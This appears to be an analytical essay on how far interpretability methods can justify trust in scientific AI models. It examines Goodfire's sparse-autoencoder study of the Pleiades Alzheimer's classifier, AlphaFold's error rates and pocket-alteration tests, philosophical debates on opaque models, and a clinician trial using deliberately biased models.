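They began with probes, small models that each learn to predict one known property from a network's internal activity. To build a probe for length, a researcher takes the embeddings of many fragments of known length and fits a simple formula that predicts the number of letters from the embedding. If the formula works on new fragments, the embedding contains the length in an accessible form. Goodfire's probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately.

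Probes show what information is present in a model, but the classifier may use only a small part of it. Pleiades might well have encoded fragment length even if length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's, because a model that generates realistic fragments has to end them at realistic points. To find out which information mattered for the diagnosis, Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

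A sparse autoencoder takes an embedding apart and puts it back together. Its first half, the encoder, turns the embedding into a much longer list of activities, one for each feature. Its second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction for each feature, which is a list of numbers as long as the embedding. It rebuilds the embedding x by multiplying each direction d by its feature's activity f and adding everything to a constant b:

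x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights of both halves to reduce the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version x̂. No one specifies the features in advance. Training also allows only a few features to be active at once. Otherwise, the network could use a little of every feature for every embedding, and no single feature would mean anything in particular.

Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, 2.2 and 1.6, and the constant was zero. One feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). If the first feature has an activity of 1 and the second has an activity of 2, the decoder computes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which matches the embedding exactly. If only one feature may be active and the encoder keeps the second at an activity of 2, the result is (1.2, 1.6), and the squared error is 1. Over many millions of embeddings, training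 favours directions that can rebuild most of them accurately with few active features.

Goodfire used a version called BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced in 2024. It limits the number of active features across a whole batch of examples. If the limit averages 20 features per fragment and a batch has 100 fragments, BatchTopK keeps the 2,000 largest activities in the batch and sets the rest to zero. An unusual fragment can then have 35 active features while an ordinary one has 10.

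The sparse autoencoder learned its features from the blood DNA in Pleiades's original training data, without any diagnoses. Goodfire then used gradient attribution to connect those features with Alzheimer's. This method estimates each feature's importance from how sharply the classifier's output changes when the feature's activity changes slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classification, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

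A feature can correlate strongly with length without representing it. For example, longer fragments have more places for methyl groups, so a feature that counts methyl groups would also correlate with length. Teams that map the same model can also find different features, as happened with language models, so the number nine may depend on this particular autoencoder.

Switching the nine features off would be a stronger test of whether the classifier depends on them. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a customer story about the work, mentions removing the main signals to look for subtler ones, but the study gives no results from this. Another test could use Prima Mente's own data. Each person's sample contains so many fragments that a researcher could pick a subset from each sample so that all the subsets have the same mix of lengths. If the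 classifier depends on length, its accuracy should fall sharply on these subsets.

Goodfire also reduced the embeddings to three dimensions and found that fragments of increasing length lay along a smooth U-shaped curve, which bent more at some lengths than at others. Goodfire suggests that the model devotes extra capacity to the biologically meaningful lengths of 147 and 167 letters. The evidence for this is hard to assess because the study reports a minimum in the curve's bending at 167 letters in one passage and a peak there in another.

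### Eleven measurements out of 2,478

Measuring a fragment's length doesn't require a neural network, so Goodfire built a proxy model, a logistic regression on fragment lengths, to test whether length alone could predict Alzheimer's.

Goodfire computed seven measurements, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than the core of a nucleosome, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidates for only 81 people. Goodfire then drew 100 random resamples of the training group, with some people appearing more than once and others left out, and kept the eleven measurements that its selection procedure picked in at least 90 of the resamples. The share of very short fragments was overrepresented among the eleven, which is consistent with cancer research, where scientists have used shortened fragments to detect disease.

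Resampling removes measurements that depend on one or two unusual people. It protects less well against chance patterns in the whole group, because all 100 resamples come from the same 81 people. If none of the 2,478 measurements were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would still pass a conventional 5 per cent significance test. The proxy's strong performance on the training group is therefore poor evidence that it works, and it has to be judged by how it did with other people.

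Goodfire also looked up which genes lie within 10,000 DNA letters of the informative regions, and found known risk genes for Alzheimer's and others with a plausible connection. But Prima Mente had chosen the regions because they distinguish cell types relevant to Alzheimer's, so plausible genes were likely to turn up nearby. Goodfire does not treat the finding as evidence of a cause.

### Twenty-five people

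The independent test group was 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the first mainly in age, method of diagnosis, and how researchers had collected and sequenced the samples. Goodfire ran the same selection procedure on two other kinds of measurement used in earlier studies, methylation and an estimate of how much of the DNA came from each cell type. The estimate is derived from methylation and can reveal that unusually many cells of one type are dying.

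| Measurements in the proxy | AUROC on the 25 people | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other two and that the other two add to it, but the group is too small to support either conclusion.

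Suppose that 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 did not. There are then 12 × 13 = 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, and the AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the proxy scores the patient higher. An AUROC of 0.78 means about 122 pairs, and 0.55 means about 86. Moving one patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes 13 pairs, so three patients could account for the whole difference between fragment length and methylation. Adding the other measurements raises the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84, a gain of about nine pairs, which is fewer than a single patient can change.

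The intervals support the same conclusion, since the one for methylation extends to 0.79, just above the score for fragment length. The difference could still be real despite the overlap. Both proxies scored the same 25 people, so a direct comparison could be more precise, but Goodfire doesn't report one. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two proxies' errors as unrelated, gives a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually look for two. The evidence for a difference would be stronger if the proxies tended to make errors on the same people.

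The test does support the claim that fragment length predicted Alzheimer's better than chance in this second group, since its interval narrowly excludes 0.5.

The poor score for methylation also applies only to Goodfire's version, which was trained on 81 people. Other small studies have had mixed results with methylation in blood DNA. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found 102 methylation sites associated with the disease, most of which also correlated with the patients' cognitive test results. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a pilot study of Finnish twins, found no significant markers for memory problems. It concluded that its method was unsuitable for comparing large groups because the amount of DNA and the parts of the genome covered varied too much between people.

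Goodfire also ran its classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where it scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But the classifier would also have scored about 0.5 if it did not work on that dataset, for example because a laboratory had prepared the samples differently. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need samples from people with Alzheimer's, people with Parkinson's and healthy people, all collected and processed in the same way.

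### Does the proxy show how Pleiades works?

Goodfire calls the proxy a distillation of Pleiades. In machine learning, distillation usually means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The study does not state whether Goodfire fitted the logistic regression to Pleiades's outputs or to the patients' diagnoses, but Goodfire chose the measurements by their "discriminative power", which suggests it used the diagnoses.

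If Goodfire fitted the proxy to the diagnoses, the proxy is evidence about blood. It shows that fragment length has some connection with Alzheimer's, and someone who didn't know about Pleiades could have built it from the same samples. The idea of looking at length came from Pleiades, and the shape of the model's embeddings helped to set the cut-off for a short fragment. A proxy fitted to Pleiades's outputs would be evidence about the model if it also matched those outputs for new patients.

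Similar accuracy can't replace that comparison. Decoding Bio notes that the combined proxy's 0.84 is close to Pleiades's own score of about 0.82, but two models can have the same AUROC and fail on different patients, just as the Clock and the Pizza both added perfectly by different methods. The simplest check would be to compare the two models' scores patient by patient, especially for patients whom Pleiades gets wrong, because a faithful proxy should get most of the same patients wrong.

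Even if the attribution is right, it recovers only part of the inference pathway. It identifies a property of single fragments that matters, but not how the second network combines the fragments from each region, or the regions into a result for the patient. A higher share of short fragments might raise the estimated risk only in some regions, or only alongside a change in methylation. The proxy adds up 11 weighted measurements, so each one affects its result separately, but the study doesn't show that Pleiades works this way.

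### Fragment length or sample handling

Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can identify what drives a model's predictions but not whether this reflects disease or an artefact of data collection. Fragment length is an obvious candidate for such an artefact because it can change after blood is drawn. Enzymes in the tube may keep cutting DNA, and burst blood cells may add their own. *Scaling Pleiades*, an article by Nebius, which provided Prima Mente's computing, notes that even samples from the same tissue can behave differently depending on handling. If staff at a memory clinic drew the patients' blood and a research team drew the healthy volunteers' blood, a delay by either group could produce a difference in fragment length unrelated to Alzheimer's.

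As a precaution, Goodfire replaced each person's measurements with their ranks among the 354 regions. If poor storage makes all of someone's fragments ten letters shorter, the regions' median lengths stay in the same order, so the ranks don't change. But enzymes cut exposed DNA more easily than DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, and the amount of exposed DNA varies between regions, so enzyme damage could change the ranks.

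The OPTIMA result is also some evidence against a handling artefact, because a storage accident in one study would be unlikely to recur in another. The same artefact could still appear in both studies if they shared a difference in how they handled samples from patients and healthy volunteers, just as men were overrepresented among the infected patients in both COVID-19 datasets. The best safeguard is to collect and process all the blood by the same procedure, without the laboratory knowing who has the disease.

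### Interests and later evidence

Both companies benefit if the finding holds. Prima Mente wants to sell diagnostics and treatments. It was also a client of Goodfire, which uses a customer story to advertise its platform. Goodfire has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its study describes the work as an early proof of concept, limited by a small sample from one place, and says larger tests are under way. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the same work "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained for general use.

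The customer story says that the markers are being validated experimentally and that a publication will follow, but neither company appears to have published one by December 2026. The abstract of a later ICML paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026), mentions tasks with blood DNA but not Alzheimer's. Outside comment has been mostly favourable and has added no new data. GEN reported that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as markers, a stronger claim than the study's own conclusion.

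Other markers for Alzheimer's have been tested in many more people. UNM Rainforest Innovations (2026), which markets inventions from the University of New Mexico, describes a blood test based on 34 circular RNA molecules that researchers developed and checked in several groups, including two of 1,221 and 551 people. This source also has a commercial interest, but a difference like the one between 0.78 and 0.55 would be easy to confirm or rule out with more than a thousand people.

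Researchers have sometimes been able to test what a biological model learned by altering the biological system itself. *Dissecting sequence determinants of DNA methylation and in silico perturbation* describes MethylAI, a model that predicts methylation from the DNA sequence. Its developers identified short sequences that seemed to control methylation and predicted how methylation there would change if CTCF, a protein that binds to DNA, were disturbed. Experiments that disturbed CTCF produced shifts that closely matched the predictions.

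Researchers can't give people Alzheimer's to test whether it shortens their DNA fragments, but they could follow people for years and check whether the fragments change as the disease develops. GEN reports that Prima Mente is running long-term studies that collect blood and brain tissue. These studies might also show whether the short fragments come from dying brain cells.

### Oh's defence of approximate explanations

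Goodfire describes its method as "hypothesis triage", a way of deciding which of many possible signals to test first. Nick Oh (2024) gives a philosophical argument for this use in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Post-hoc explanations, such as SHAP values or feature attributions, are produced for a finished model. Oh distinguishes the real phenomenon, the model's approximation of it, and the explanation, which approximates the model. Critics usually judge an explanation by how well it matches the model, but Oh thinks scientists should care more about what an explanation helps them learn about the phenomenon.

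He bases the argument on two principles. The first, which he calls mediated understanding, is that an explanation suggests a hypothesis, specialists judge it against what they know, and experiments test it. The results then help researchers choose better explanations. The second, bounded factivity, is that an explanation may simplify as long as its users state where it departs from the truth. Physicists and biologists routinely simplify this way.

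Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in stained sections of pancreas. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. Explanations of the network also highlighted fat cells, so the researchers measured the distance from fat cells to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, the source of the sample and the staining method. This result depends on measured distances, so it would hold even if the explanation had misdescribed the network.

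For the same reason, some of the objections above don't undermine Goodfire's hypothesis. If fragment length predicts Alzheimer's in several thousand people whose blood a laboratory has handled uniformly, scientists will have learned something about the disease, whether or not Pleiades relies on length in the way Goodfire thinks. But nearly all of the justification would then come from the larger test, and the explanation's contribution would be to suggest what to measure. That can be valuable when there are thousands of candidates and laboratory time is expensive. How valuable depends on how often such suggestions turn out to be right, which can't be estimated from one untested suggestion. Researchers who knew the work on cancer might have tried fragment length without Pleiades.

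Oh's reply to Rudin is less convincing. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Oh answers that a readable model also only approximates the world, so accepting one kind of approximation is like accepting the other. But the graphs in the pneumonia model describe its calculation exactly, even if they are wrong about pneumonia. Goodfire's account could be wrong about Alzheimer's, about Pleiades, or about both, and a failed prediction would not show which. Oh also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. He takes this as a reason to use methods designed for one specific question.

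He also assumes from the start that the model approximates the phenomenon well. For the Alzheimer's classifier, this is still in doubt, since it learned from 81 people. He admits that he has not made bounded factivity measurable, so it is unclear how much an explanation may simplify before scientists should stop relying on it. For Pleiades, one measure could be how often the proxy and the full model agree about individual patients.

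Doctors may need that figure soon, because Prima Mente is piloting Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. The model is meant to help sort patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease and manage waiting lists. A doctor at one of the sites could read the proxy's weights in a few minutes, but the study uses Pleiades rather than the 11 measurements, so the doctor would not know whether those weights had anything to do with a patient's score.

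## AlphaFold: relying on a model that has not been reconstructed

AlphaFold is a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict the shapes of proteins. Biologists have relied on it for years without a reconstruction of how it works, as doctors in the SANDBOX study will rely on Pleiades.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are linked. Each residue forms part of the chain's backbone and carries a side chain, a group of atoms that differs between kinds of residue. In water the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this is slow and expensive and does not work for every protein. In 2020 the main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, held about 170,000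 structures. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted more than 200 million.

AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence of residues and a set of related sequences, mostly from other species. Residues that touch tend to change together during evolution, because a change in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. The related sequences therefore contain clues about which residues are close together. The network has 48 blocks that each update a list of numbers for every residue and another for every pair of residues. A final part turns these numbers into atom positions.

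DeepMind's engineers designed this architecture and built some biology into it, but they cannot state the rule the trained network uses to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. As the philosopher Zakharova points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), biology also has no general theory of folding to compare the network with.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. A molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and models that predict the protein and the ligand together are called co-folding models. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position in 80.5 per cent of cases, and in 93.2 per cent when given the binding pocket. An ångström (Å)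 is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. Conventional software that scores physical interactions does so in about 60 per cent of cases when given the pocket.

Crystallographers need a rough model of a protein to interpret its X-ray data, and AlphaFold can supply one. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where a prediction worked after every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. Errors do limited harm here because the X-ray data can expose them. Drug developers depend on AlphaFold more heavily. Zakharova describes projects that take a predicted shape from the AlphaFold database, generate molecules to fit it and test the molecules in a laboratory without ever testing the shape.

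### Blind tests and confidence scores

Biologists accepted AlphaFold on the basis of independent tests. Every two years, structure predictors enter a competition called CASP, in which they receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* credits the wide adoption of such models to these tests and to the many experimental checks that followed. A blind test stops developers from adjusting a model to known answers. The COVID-19 classifiers got yes-or-no diagnoses right from stray cues, but it is much harder to get the positions of thousands of atoms right that way.

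A good record in competition is not enough for a biologist to decide whether to believe the prediction for one particular protein. AlphaFold therefore gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It is based on LDDT, a measure that compares the distances between nearby atoms in a predicted structure with those in the real one. During training, the network learned to estimate LDDT for its own predictions. Biologists treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and one above 70 as reasonably high.

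The score gives a researcher some of what a reconstruction would, since it indicates which parts of a prediction to rely on. But it gives no reasons that a biologist could examine, and its value depends on how often it is right.

### How often confident predictions are wrong

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compares AlphaFold 2's predictions with crystal structures published between December 2021 and May 2022. It measures the distance between the predicted and published positions of each residue's central backbone atom. To see how much two experiments differ, it also compares pairs of crystal structures of the same protein packed in different kinds of crystal.

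| Confidence score | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores are informative, because errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But even in the highest confidence band, one residue in ten was more than 2 Å off, twice the rate between pairs of experimental structures. If errors were independent, a pocket lined by ten residues from that band would have a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one such error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster and some come from shifts of whole sections of a protein, which can leave a pocket intact.

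Side chains matter most for drugs because they do much to hold a ligand in place. Terwilliger and colleagues attached AlphaFold's side chains to the experimental backbones, so that backbone errors would not be counted again as side-chain errors. Among residues with scores of at least 70, 20 per cent of side chains pointed somewhere different from the published structure, and 7 per cent of all side chains clearly contradicted the X-ray data. The figures for pairs of crystal structures were 6 and 2 per cent. The researchers had used AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret the X-ray data, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Errors were just as common among the 733 residues that biologists had chosen to discuss in their papers.

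The sample was small and unusually easy. About 86 per cent of its residues scored above 90, compared with 36 per cent of those in human proteins, so the figures for the lower bands rest on few cases. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming important details by experiment. An error of 1 Å hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead someone fitting a drug into a binding pocket.

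### Ruining the pocket

These comparisons show how often AlphaFold is right about natural proteins. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested what AlphaFold 3 and three similar models (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) rely on. They altered the pockets where ligands bind, much as DeGrave and colleagues had edited X-rays.

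Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a negatively charged tail, and positively charged side chains in the pocket hold it in place. The researchers made three altered versions of the pocket, each replacing the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP. They also simulated the forces between the atoms to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in each version.

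| Replacement for the 11 residues | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket, within 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | ATP in the same place |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | ATP fully in the pocket (two models), or shifted but still drawn to it (two models) |
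| Residues of opposite size and polarity | 0% | ATP in the original pocket |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks. ATP often stayed in the glycine pocket in the simulation too, because it could still bind to the backbone and nothing blocked it, so a model that places it there may be right. The other two replacements give clearer evidence. Eleven bulky rings should leave no room for ATP, and in some of the predicted structures, atoms of the protein and the ligand overlapped, which is physically impossible.

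Masters and colleagues then applied the same changes to 285 protein-ligand complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, it placed the ligand correctly in 78 per cent of the unaltered proteins. After the pocket was altered, it still put the ligand in the same place in 42 to 52 per cent, depending on the replacement. More than half of the correct placements therefore survived the loss of the interactions that were supposed to explain them. The proportion was similar at other confidence levels, so a user could not have spotted the problem from the score. Nobody ran simulations or laboratory tests on all 285 complexes, so some of these ligands might really have stayed in place.

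Masters and colleagues also changed the ligand and kept the protein the same. When they replaced ATP's negative tail with positive groups, it never stayed bound in the simulations. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, but only once it had three positive charges, and the other two models hardly moved it. In another test, they added methyl groups to glucose, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. In the simulation, the chance of binding fell from 91 to 81 per cent with one methyl group and to 6 per cent with two. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually. Chai-1 moved it out after a single methyl group, which they count in its favour, although their simulation suggests that the glucose would usually still bind at that point.

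### Physics or family resemblance

Masters and colleagues conclude that the models place ligands according to patterns in the whole protein sequence, not the forces in the pocket. They suggest this happens because replacing 11 of about 300 residues barely affects a database search, so the model receives nearly the same related sequences as before, and these are still typical of a protein that binds ATP.

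Memory of particular structures can't be the whole explanation. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme bound to a drug-like inhibitor that was in none of the training sets. Three of the four models initially placed the inhibitor correctly, and all three kept it there after every replacement. The number of training examples also didn't predict which of AlphaFold 3's placements would change. However, MEK1 belongs to the same large family of enzymes as CDK2, and its inhibitor sits where ATP would bind, so the training data included many similar pockets. The evidence is consistent with the models having learned where proteins of a given family usually bind other molecules.

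That cue is very useful for natural proteins, because evolution seldom preserves a protein whose essential pocket no longer works, but it becomes a shortcut when a chemist deliberately changes the pocket.

AlphaFold 2's predictions can also change too much when a protein's sequence changes slightly. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) reports proteins for which replacing only five residues, out of hundreds or thousands, produced a very different predicted shape. The replacements were of kinds common in evolution, and such changes seldom refold a real protein, so at least some of these predictions are probably wrong.

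### Looking inside the folding networks

Researchers have begun to reconstruct parts of what these networks compute. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how Boltz-1, OpenFold and ESMFold predict whether a stretch of protein forms a helix (a coil) or a hairpin (two strands side by side). OpenFold is a faithful copy of AlphaFold 2's design, and ESMFold replaces the database search with a language model trained on protein sequences.

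Researchers used a kind of swap that others had tried on small networks. They copied the model's internal activity for a hairpin into a run on a protein with a helix in the same place, and vice versa. Copying the activity in all 48 blocks worked in about 4,000 of 10,000 attempts.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the successful swaps one block at a time. Copying the numbers for single residues worked only in roughly the first eight blocks, while copying the numbers for pairs began to work around block 25. They infer that the early blocks pass chemical information, such as electric charge, from the residues to the pairs, and that later blocks turn the pair numbers into a map of distances.

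To test the role of charge, they found a direction in the network's activity that separates positive from negative residues. Pushing the two halves of a helical stretch towards opposite charges made hairpins form in all three networks. Pushing both strands of a hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 Å further apart in ESMFold. Opposite charges attract and like charges repel, so a biochemist would recognise and accept this step.

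It may still not be a calculation of forces, because natural hairpins often have opposite charges facing each other, and a network that had only learned this association would respond in the same way. Boltz-1, which formed hairpins when Lu and colleagues changed its charges, was also slow to move a positively charged ligand out of a positively charged pocket. The swaps cover two simple shapes, and the single-block analysis leaves out the 60 per cent of attempts that failed.

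Other work is more directly relevant to AlphaFold 3. *AlphaInterp* concludes from the network's internal activity that it relies mainly on the comparison with related sequences and much less on the protein's own sequence, which fits Masters and colleagues' explanation. *bish-bash-fold* used internal features of structure predictors to forecast laboratory properties of designed proteins, such as whether they would dissolve. These forecasts were more accurate than ones based on the confidence score, so the networks contain useful information about likely failures that the score leaves out.

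Two further projects have trained sparse autoencoders on folding networks. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) traces a folding circuit in ESMFold, and *PairSAE* (2026) finds biophysically meaningful features that may help explain predictions of how tightly a drug binds. Nobody has yet combined these pieces of an inference pathway into an account that a chemist could use to decide which placements to doubt.

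### Durán: reliability without transparency

The philosopher Juan Durán argues in *Beyond transparency* (2025) that scientists do not need such an account. He defends computational reliabilism, in which the evidence that an algorithm tends to produce true outputs comes from "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm. Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy and validation. Others concern how well the algorithm draws on established science and expert knowledge, or whether the scientific community has tested, debated and replicated its results.

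AlphaFold does well on all of these. It won blind competitions, its design uses what biologists know about evolution, and independent crystallographers such as Terwilliger and colleagues have checked its results. Under Durán's scheme, accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and it reached an AUROC of 0.954. Durán dismisses the network because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no body of science connects it with the shape of a mouth.

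Durán also uses this case to argue against transparency, saying that it would have justified believing the network's verdicts. His argument is unconvincing if transparency includes judging the network's steps. Anyone who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have a good reason to reject its verdicts, as Durán partly concedes in a footnote.

Zakharova argues that computational reliabilism cannot cover predictions for unknown proteins, since there is neither data nor theory to check them against. This underrates the blind competitions, in which the competitors did not know the structures either. Her stronger point is that knowing AlphaFold is usually right is not enough to know the shape of one particular protein, just as knowing that only one lottery ticket in a million wins is not enough to know that your own ticket will lose. She nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold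 produces scientific knowledge, because she thinks science as a whole can know something that no individual can follow.

### Duede: neither an instrument nor an expert

Eamon Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but denies that a good record is enough. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that training often yields many models with equally good test scores that behave differently in use. For example, all four co-folding models placed ATP in the natural CDK2 pocket but disagreed once the researchers changed the ligand.

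He then asks whether we could trust deep learning in the way we trust instruments, simulations or experts. People relied on litmus for centuries without understanding its chemistry, but a physical process connected the acid with the colour and would work the same way next time. No such process connects a protein with AlphaFold's output. A computer simulation applies principles that someone can state and defend, but nobody can state the principles that a trained network applies. We can trust experts because other experts can examine their reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's reputation, but only because somebody has checked the proof.

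This is a good account of why AlphaFold's record cannot simply be extended to new uses, but it is less persuasive about uses that resemble the tests. A biologist who looks up a natural protein in the database has a measured error rate for residues with the same confidence score, which is more than most people have when they consult an expert. Duede thinks the missing justification may come from experiments on the models themselves, though he calls such experiments promising but immature. Lu and colleagues and Masters and colleagues have done experiments of this kind.

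### Koskinen and Peters: who answers for the result

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks the problem with opaque AI concerns trust between scientists. Large research projects depend on people who cannot check each other's work, so they have to trust each other, and in her view only someone who can take responsibility deserves that kind of trust. A biologist who doesn't understand a microscope can use it because somebody else does and will answer for it. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that nobody can do this for opaque AI, since not even its developers know everything relevant to how it works. She thinks an earlier version of Durán's theory describes scientists' practice accurately but confuses reliance on a tool with trust in a person.

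Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. He argues that scientists need trustworthy colleagues who have tested the system properly, but do not need a colleague who understands it. This seems right for protein shapes, because a crystallographer can vouch for the test without understanding how the network works.

Uwe Peters replies to Koskinen that human experts are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the plaques, her training and her record, but she cannot list everything that influenced her judgement. If trust required full transparency, nobody could trust scientists either. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, proposes that scientists can trust developers whose models are accurate, validated by experts, designed with scientists and continually monitored. The models must also come with explanations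 that are understandable and sufficiently faithful.

Koskinen, whom Peters quotes, answers that researchers must be able to explain the basis of a classification on request, so that others can judge the choices behind it. This matters more when classifying involves values, as when researchers decide which patients count as ill, than when a model predicts the position of an atom, which anyone with a crystal of the protein and an X-ray source can check. Peters is right that complete transparency is too much to ask, but his last condition is demanding, and AlphaFold does not clearly meet it. Its confidence score indicates how sure a biologist should be of a prediction but does not explain the prediction.

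### Beyond the tested range

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations for cancer patients often disagreed with those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. AlphaFold may likewise be reliable for a natural protein but not for a version whose pocket a chemist has redesigned. CASP and the crystal comparisons support its predictions for natural proteins but provide little evidence about redesigned ones. The confidence score does not supply that evidence, because the network learned to estimate its errors from natural proteins too.

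Drug resistance is a practical case. A tumour can become resistant when a mutation changes the pocket where a drug binds, and drug developers want to predict which mutations will do this. A single change may be enough, but Masters and colleagues changed seven or more residues at once in their two main examples, so their results do not measure how AlphaFold 3 handles resistance mutations. Still, AlphaFold 3 left a ligand in a pocket full of phenylalanine, which gives no reassurance about its predictions for subtler changes.

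Users are advised to look for overlapping atoms, repeat the prediction with different random starting points, and run a physical simulation or an experiment before relying on the result. None of these checks requires knowing how the model works. A reconstruction would be useful earlier, because a developer could use it to identify which of a thousand mutations the model is likely to get wrong and test those in the laboratory.

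## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

A doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe has much less time to check a model's diagnosis than a biologist has to test an AlphaFold prediction in a laboratory, and may be the last person able to catch a mistake. Regulators have hoped that explanations would help. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical software, has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

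### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this hope in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, each clinician reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the person had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

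According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians first diagnosed two patients alone, to establish a baseline, then six with predictions from a model, and then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model and three from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model most, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

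AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the results.

| Help from a model | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None (both groups together) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps reduced that loss by about a fifth, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians accepting diagnoses that their patients did not have, which lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly judged not to have it.

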